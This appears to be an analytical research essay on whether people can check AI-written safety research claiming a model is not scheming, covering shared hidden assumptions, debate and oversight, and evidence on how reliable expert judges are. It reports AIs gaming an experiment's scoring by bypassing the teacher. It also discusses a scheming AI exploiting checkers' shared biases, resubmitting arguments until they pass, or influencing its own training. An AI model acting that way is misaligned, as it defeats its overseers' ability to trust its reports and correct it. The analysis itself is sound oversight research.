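Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each with some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, which says roughly that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. Scheming looks very unlikely if we treat the papers as independent, but they may all be worthless if the assumption they share is wrong.

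They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that the AI is scheming, and each paper reports a test that the AI passed. An AI that isn't scheming always passes. If the assumption is true, a scheming AI passes each test half the time. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming AI passes every test.

A scheming AI then passes any single test with probability

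0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 = 0.55.

Someone who treats *n* papers as independent will think that a scheming AI passes all the tests with probability 0.55ⁿ. The correct probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ,

because a false assumption affects all the papers at once.

| Papers | Probability of scheming, if treated as independent | Correct probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
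| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the careless assessment understates the risk by a factor of about 40, although none of the papers contains a mistake. A developer who discounts each paper separately for the 10% chance that its assumption is false gets 0.06%, which is still too low because the discount has to apply to all the papers together. Writing 90 more papers hardly reduces the real risk.

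Using different assumptions helps much more. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the probability of scheming would be about 0.4%. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer studies that could not all fail for the same reason, even if each is a little weaker.

Real collections of research are harder to sort out because nobody has a list of the assumptions the papers share. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal those assumptions. Suppose two papers each have an independent 50% chance of being wrong, and a third is wrong whenever exactly one of them is. The errors in any two of the three papers look unrelated, but knowing whether two of them are wrong is enough to work out whether the third is.

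The dependence can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new AI that learns to influence its own training. Every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

Engineers who write safety cases have used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Alignment researchers could do the same, but the diagrams would include only the connections that someone had thought of. A developer could also ask an AI to pick the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the AI's judgement.

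### How much of this depends on expert disagreement

Expert disagreement plays only a small part in this argument. Bowkis and colleagues use it to define crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy tasks, on which they may reasonably disagree. They use it again when they predict that some parts of a safety assessment will remain difficult however finely people divide the work.

Their main claim is that people's judgement is systematically flawed, and disagreement doesn't establish that. They support it with the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely agreed that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, and they were wrong. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea. If alignment experts all agreed, the worry about systematic error would be just as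 serious, and people would probably pay less attention to it.

The aether was a reasonable guess until someone tested it, because other familiar waves travel through a medium, so it is an imperfect example of bad judgement. It still fits the argument because physicists corrected their mistake through experiments rather than by judging the old arguments better. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers will lack safe experiments on the most important question, which is how a dangerous AI behaves once it could do serious harm.

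The rest of the argument doesn't depend on experts disagreeing. Training rewards approval even when all reviewers approve of the same things, and the ten papers would mislead a developer even if its experts were unanimous. Disputes between human researchers can't reveal much about these problems, because the researchers don't share a single set of neural network weights and haven't been trained on millions of verdicts. The record of human disagreement could therefore make AI-written research look easier to check than it is.

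### Two remedies with missing parts

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AIs must do the difficult fuzzy tasks well the first time, and that training on human approval won't achieve this. They consider two alternatives.

Developers could train AIs on easier tasks and rely on the skill generalising to harder ones. For example, they may want an AI that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably mark such designs, so developers could instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are already known. An AI that predicts them well might have learned what makes models honest, or only how models behave in those tests. To find out which, someone would have to judge the new experiments it designs, which people do badly.

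People sometimes cite AIs' skill at writing as evidence that training on tasks with clear answers also improves performance on tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers could train AIs on it directly. A better theory of how skills transfer between tasks would help, but nobody has one yet.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which includes methods like debate. The paper criticises debate, although Geoffrey Irving, one of its four authors, helped invent the method. These methods divide a question into smaller ones and rely on people to answer the simplest ones correctly. In a safety assessment, one of those might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI is scheming. Experts could disagree about that too. Dividing a question still helps if the smaller questions are easier than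 the original, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

The answers also have to be put back together. A deductive argument fails if one step is false, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other. People debating any one of the ten papers would find nothing wrong with it.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests of possible solutions. One AI could hide errors in a collection of papers, and reviewers could try to find them with AI help. Non-specialists could use AI to answer questions that specialists can mark. An AI could also condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and the developer could score these papers by how well another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but it wouldn't remove a mistake shared by the original research, because a summary that accurately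 conveyed wrong conclusions would still score highly.

### Using research that people can check to improve the rest

Carlsmith is more hopeful that developers can solve these problems step by step. They could first automate the empirical research that people can check, and then have AIs run huge numbers of experiments on the methods people use to check everything else.

Several of his examples use questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach them. Developers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets those people spot them. They could train an AI only on text written before a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened afterwards. To study how AIs generalise,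 they could train one on easy problems, test it on medium ones, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems too hard for people to mark.

This plan isn't circular. Carlsmith compares it to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require the builders to make much progress in physics first. But he says any safety case for such an AI would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

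Someone also has to judge whether success at string theory tells us anything about success at alignment, and no experiment on string theory can answer that. Suppose a test catches a scheming AI 99% of the time if the test is relevant, and never if it isn't. If *r* is the probability that it is relevant, a passed test multiplies the odds of scheming by

1 − 0.99*r*.

Two experts both start with a 20% probability of scheming and accept how the experimenters ran the test. One thinks *r* is 99% and ends up with a 0.5% probability of scheming, while the other thinks *r* is 50% and ends up with 11.2%. Even a perfect test would lower the second expert's estimate only to about 11.1%.

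People do make good predictions about situations nobody has tested. Before Carlsmith hands Bob a butcher knife, he is confident that Bob won't stab him with it. He knows Bob, and he knows a lot about how people behave with knives. Developers have much less experience with new kinds of AI.

They could get some of that experience by treating relevance judgements as forecasts. Before testing a new model, researchers could write down how far they expect the results from the previous one to carry over, then compare that with what they find. Chen and colleagues have provided a little evidence of this kind by showing that methods the AIs found on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. With enough of these comparisons, developers could learn whose relevance judgements to trust, at least about behaviour that shows up in tests. The comparisons would be of little use for an AI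 that behaves well in every test because it knows it is being watched, since a forecast that it would behave well would be counted as correct.

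## Which explanations support pessimism about checking

When no test can settle a question in time, a developer has to rely on people's judgement of the arguments. Whether the long dispute among alignment experts is evidence that this judgement is unreliable depends on why they still disagree.

| Explanation | Signs it predicts | Cases that show them | What it implies about checking AI-written arguments | What would help |
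|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable judges | Verdicts change on a second reading or with the wording, and judges miss errors | Peer review; philosophers and the disease problem; people who talked to a single AI adviser | People will approve many bad arguments, and training will exploit any bias they share | More judges and time against noise; outside evidence against shared bias |
| Underdetermination | Experts agree about single steps, and change their views when evidence arrives | Quantum mechanics; forecasters between 2025 and 2026 | Judges may be skilled, but the right verdict is often "not shown" | New experiments; credit for withholding a verdict |
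| Sorting and incentives | Opinions follow employers, teachers and friends | Physics conferences; AI safety researchers and other AI researchers | A company's own panel may fail where other people would succeed | Mixed panels; pay for finding errors |
| Hidden assumptions | The dispute moves to a narrower question once someone states the assumption | Christiano and Wentworth; the forecasters' dates for AI displacing humans | AI help may expose assumptions, but AI-written arguments may bring new ones | Debates that look for the crux; critics unlike the author |

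The comparison matters mostly for conceptual research, because people have much less to judge when a benchmark can score the work.

People may favour an explanation of a dispute for reasons that have little to do with the dispute itself. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017) reports a survey of Americans about 56 forecasts. Respondents who had little education, or who said they knew little about a topic, were the most likely to blame disputes on the experts' incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias.

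### Unreliable judges

Of the explanations, poor judgement most directly supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, and there is some evidence of it among AI safety researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten of them score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing it with a partner. Before the discussion, two researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each picked the better proposal only about 62% of the time.

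Real checking could be easier than this. An AI had already filtered the proposals for quality, so many may have been about equally good. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. That fits the schedule of 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals.

More judges would reduce noise of this kind, but not a bias that they all share. People who share a bias tend to agree, so a long dispute is poor evidence of a shared bias. The alignment dispute could come from noise, or from two camps with opposite biases. We can learn very little from it about errors that both camps make.

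### Underdetermination

If the evidence fits several answers, a dispute says nothing against the experts' skill. Skilled experts should then agree about single arguments more often than about conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short texts defending a position, on subjects such as ethics and AI safety, along with critiques of each text. Experts rated the critiques from 0 to 1. One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

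1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that step 1 already contains an "ought". This is plausible but mistaken, because step 1 is only a claim about what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while the AI Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that step 2 contains the moral claim, since anyone who says that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true also endorses her moral beliefs. The same experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is", but these experts agreed on which critique works.

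That is a single example, chosen by the researchers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques. Based on how much the experts agreed, the researchers estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect match with the human ratings. So the ratings contain some noise, but far less than the preferences among research proposals. However, Cooper rated nearly all the critiques and most of the other raters were co-authors, so the raters could share a bias.

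Skilled judges can still do harm by giving a verdict when they should withhold one. Suppose an AI writes 100 arguments that its successor is safe, and the available evidence can settle only 40 of them. Two judges each get 36 of those 40 right. On the remaining 60, one judge guesses and approves 30, while the other says each time that the argument doesn't settle the matter. A test using only questions with known answers would give both judges the same score, although the one who guesses is much more dangerous.

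Baig and colleagues have some evidence that researchers can tell when to withhold judgment. They asked each researcher how confident they were, and measured how often that researcher agreed with people outside their own discussion pair.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

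Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it seems to have made strong confidence more informative. If both researchers were equally accurate, 68% agreement would mean that each was right about 80% of the time. But only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, so the 68% could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. A panel that decided only those comparisons would also leave about four fifths of the total undecided. That may be the right outcome, but it would frustrate a developer who needed an answer.

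### Sorting and incentives

If people hold their views mainly because of their friends and employers, a company should distrust its current panel, but other people might still judge well. In the debate experiment on COVID-19, belonging to a camp did not stop people from learning.

Sorting also does not easily explain the low agreement in *TASTE*. The ten researchers came from one AI safety fellowship and one AI safety research centre, so if their community had shaped their judgement, they should have had similar opinions. They may have agreed about the dangers of AI without agreeing about which research is worth doing.

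A company can change its panel much faster than anyone can improve human judgement. It could invite checkers from several camps, hide who wrote an argument, or pay people for the errors they find. But the company whose product depends on the verdict usually chooses the panel, so an outside body may have to appoint it. Qualified outsiders may also be scarce, because people who know enough to check alignment research usually learned it by joining the field. Training capable people who have no stake in the dispute would take time, but it wouldn't require better human judgement.

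### Hidden assumptions

If hidden assumptions cause a disagreement, there is some reason for optimism about checking, provided somebody can find them. The Forecasting Research Institute's long discussions revealed one such assumption, about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, one scholar wrote that their studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. This resolved neither dispute, but it moved each to a question that people could investigate.

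AIs might speed up this search. *Research agenda interpretive debate* proposes having AIs compare two interpretations of another AI's behaviour. The comparison should produce a pair of more specific claims about what causes the behaviour, and the difference between these claims should be easier to investigate than the original disagreement. This is a research plan, so it is weak evidence that the method would work on alignment disputes.

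One reason for pessimism is that an AI-written argument may have no opponent who rejects its assumptions, especially if the critic is a copy of the author. In a dispute between people, someone who rejects an assumption is likely to notice when an opponent relies on it. Suppose a critic has a 20% chance of noticing an assumption. Ten independent critics would all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten copies that always miss the same things would all miss it 80% of the time, the same as a single critic.

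Current AIs also seem to be worse than experts at some of this work. Claude Fable 5, the best AI in *TASTE*, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs in the final test, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Newer AIs may do better. According to Cooper and colleagues, scores on conceptual reasoning had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. An AI might also help by listing an argument's assumptions, even if people don't trust its overall verdict.

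### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Lasting disagreement shows that the parties aren't the ideal reasoners of Aumann's theorem. But each of the four explanations describes a way real people differ from this ideal, so all four predict lasting disagreement.

Suppose someone starts by giving each explanation a 25% chance of being the main one, and then updates by

new weight ∝ old weight × chance of the finding under that explanation.

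The example uses two findings that should distinguish between the explanations: experts largely agree about single critiques, but safety researchers working alone hardly agree about research proposals. "Accuracy" is the share of AI-written conceptual arguments that checkers judge correctly, assuming half the arguments are good and counting "not shown" as a rejection. All the numbers are invented.

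| If the main explanation is | Checkers' accuracy | Chance of lasting disagreement | Chance that experts agree about critiques | Chance that they hardly agree about proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable judges | 55% | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| Underdetermination | 90% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Sorting | 75% | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Hidden assumptions | 65% | 75% | 60% | 40% |

If sorting is the explanation, people from one community should agree about both the critiques and the proposals, so sorting gets a high number for the critiques and a low one for the proposals. The next table shows the weights after each finding.

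| | Unreliable judges | Underdetermination | Sorting | Hidden assumptions | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 71.3% |
| Lasting disagreement | 25% | 27% | 23% | 25% | 71.5% |
| Agreement about critiques | 8% | 36% | 31% | 25% | 76.2% |
| Little agreement about proposals | 18% | 38% | 17% | 27% | 74.5% |

The years of argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano change expected accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while the agreement about critiques raises it by almost five. Someone who knew about the proposals but not the critiques would assign a 44% probability to judges being unreliable and expect an accuracy of 67.5%.

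The result depends heavily on the probability that unreliable judges would agree about critiques. Setting it at 20% assumes that their errors are mostly noise. If they mostly share a bias, they could agree closely and still be wrong. Raising this probability alone to 60% raises the final weight of unreliable judges to 40% and lowers expected accuracy to 69.3%. We would therefore learn more about whether people can check AI-written arguments from tests for shared bias than from more examples of experts disagreeing.

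### Explanations as shares of one gap

Several explanations can contribute to the same dispute, but the calculation assumes that only one is true. We can allow for a mixture by treating each weight as the share of contested verdicts that an explanation accounts for. Equal shares again give an expected accuracy of 71.3%. Learning that the dispute has lasted doesn't change the shares, because almost any mixture could produce a lasting dispute.

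Baig and colleagues estimated such shares for their proposals by recording the researchers' discussions and using a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. The last column matches each cause to the closest explanation, though several of these matches are rough judgements.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Unreliable judges |
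| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Unreliable judges |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Unreliable judges |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Underdetermination |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Hidden assumptions |
| Unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Hidden assumptions |
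| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

Unreliable judgement therefore accounts for 32% of the disagreements, underdetermination for 23% and hidden assumptions for 26%. If the remaining 19% has the accuracy assumed for sorting, expected accuracy is

0.32 × 55 + 0.23 × 90 + 0.26 × 65 + 0.19 × 75 ≈ 69.5%.

The table has no row for sorting, but that isn't evidence against it, because people rarely explain a preference by saying that their colleagues share it. Sorting could still have caused many of the differences in expectations and weights.

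The shares are probably different in the long alignment dispute. Two people who have argued for years have had time to correct misreadings, so most of their remaining disagreement should have other causes. If we exclude misreadings and confusing text, the same calculation gives 73.8%. But an employee checking hundreds of AI-written papers is more like the researchers who had ten minutes per proposal. For that employee, reading errors may matter more than the deep disagreements that the alignment dispute is known for.

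The two calculations also have different practical consequences. Under the first, which uses probabilities, there is an 18% chance that checkers are barely better than a coin flip, in which case more careful reading might not help them much. Under the second, which uses shares, a developer can improve accuracy on one group of proposals at a time. If clearer writing and a second reading raised accuracy on the misread and confusing proposals from 55% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise by about 8 points. Stating every hidden assumption would add at most 6.5 points.

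### Whether safety requires assuming the worst

These averages are relevant even if anyone who takes safety seriously should plan as if the judges were unreliable, because planning for a possibility doesn't require believing it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits Mary Phuong with separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the cases where they do. For example, cryptographers design systems as if someone were reading every message, but they don't believe that someone always is.

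It is likewise sensible for a developer to design a checking process that would still work if the judges were poor, and doing so doesn't require believing that poor judgement explains the alignment dispute. That belief could be harmful if it led the developer to spend the whole budget on more and better judges when the problem was missing experiments.

The essay also points out that effort may achieve little in the worst cases. If the chance of success *p* follows a logistic curve, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to

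*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.25 when success has a 50% chance and about 0.01 when it has a 1% chance, so the same progress is worth about 25 times as much in the first case. If human judgement were too poor for any checking process to succeed, improving the process would be wasted effort, and the developer should do something else, such as stop.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns a decision to release a dangerous AI. At the 74.5% accuracy from the first calculation, with equal error rates on good and bad arguments, about a quarter of the approved arguments would be bad. That is far too many for a decision that could be catastrophic, so even a developer who was fairly optimistic about human judgement would need evidence beyond the checkers' approval.

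### Whether the explanations matter if the AI may mislead

A harder objection is that these explanations assume people are arguing honestly. Yudkowsky and Christiano may disagree because the evidence is thin, but an AI trying to mislead its readers could exploit that. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* says that worst-case reasoning is right when someone is optimising against you. If ten people check a misaligned AI's plan for tricks, the AI will probably find one that they all miss, however rare such tricks are.

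AIs can exploit weak checks without a hidden agenda. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, AIs working as researchers in an earlier Anthropic experiment repeatedly tried to game the scoring. Their task was to find ways for an AI to learn from a weaker teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and bypassed the teacher.

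The objection is right that a record of disputes between honest people can't show how well judges would resist such an author. The explanations still matter, because they describe the weaknesses the author could exploit. If judges share a bias, the AI can appeal to it. If they overlook an assumption, the AI can build its argument on it. If their verdicts are noisy, the AI can resubmit an argument until it passes, unless someone counts the attempts. But if skilled judges disagree only because the evidence is thin, and they withhold judgment in those cases, the AI has far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

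Suppose judges approve 90% of good arguments. A misleading AI might get 80% of its bad arguments past judges whose shared bias it knows, but only 20% past skilled judges who withhold verdicts. Approval then multiplies the odds that an argument is good by

90/80 ≈ 1.1 in the first case, and 90/20 = 4.5 in the second.

These rates are also invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would have to tell an AI to mislead people with bad arguments and count how many of those arguments people accept.
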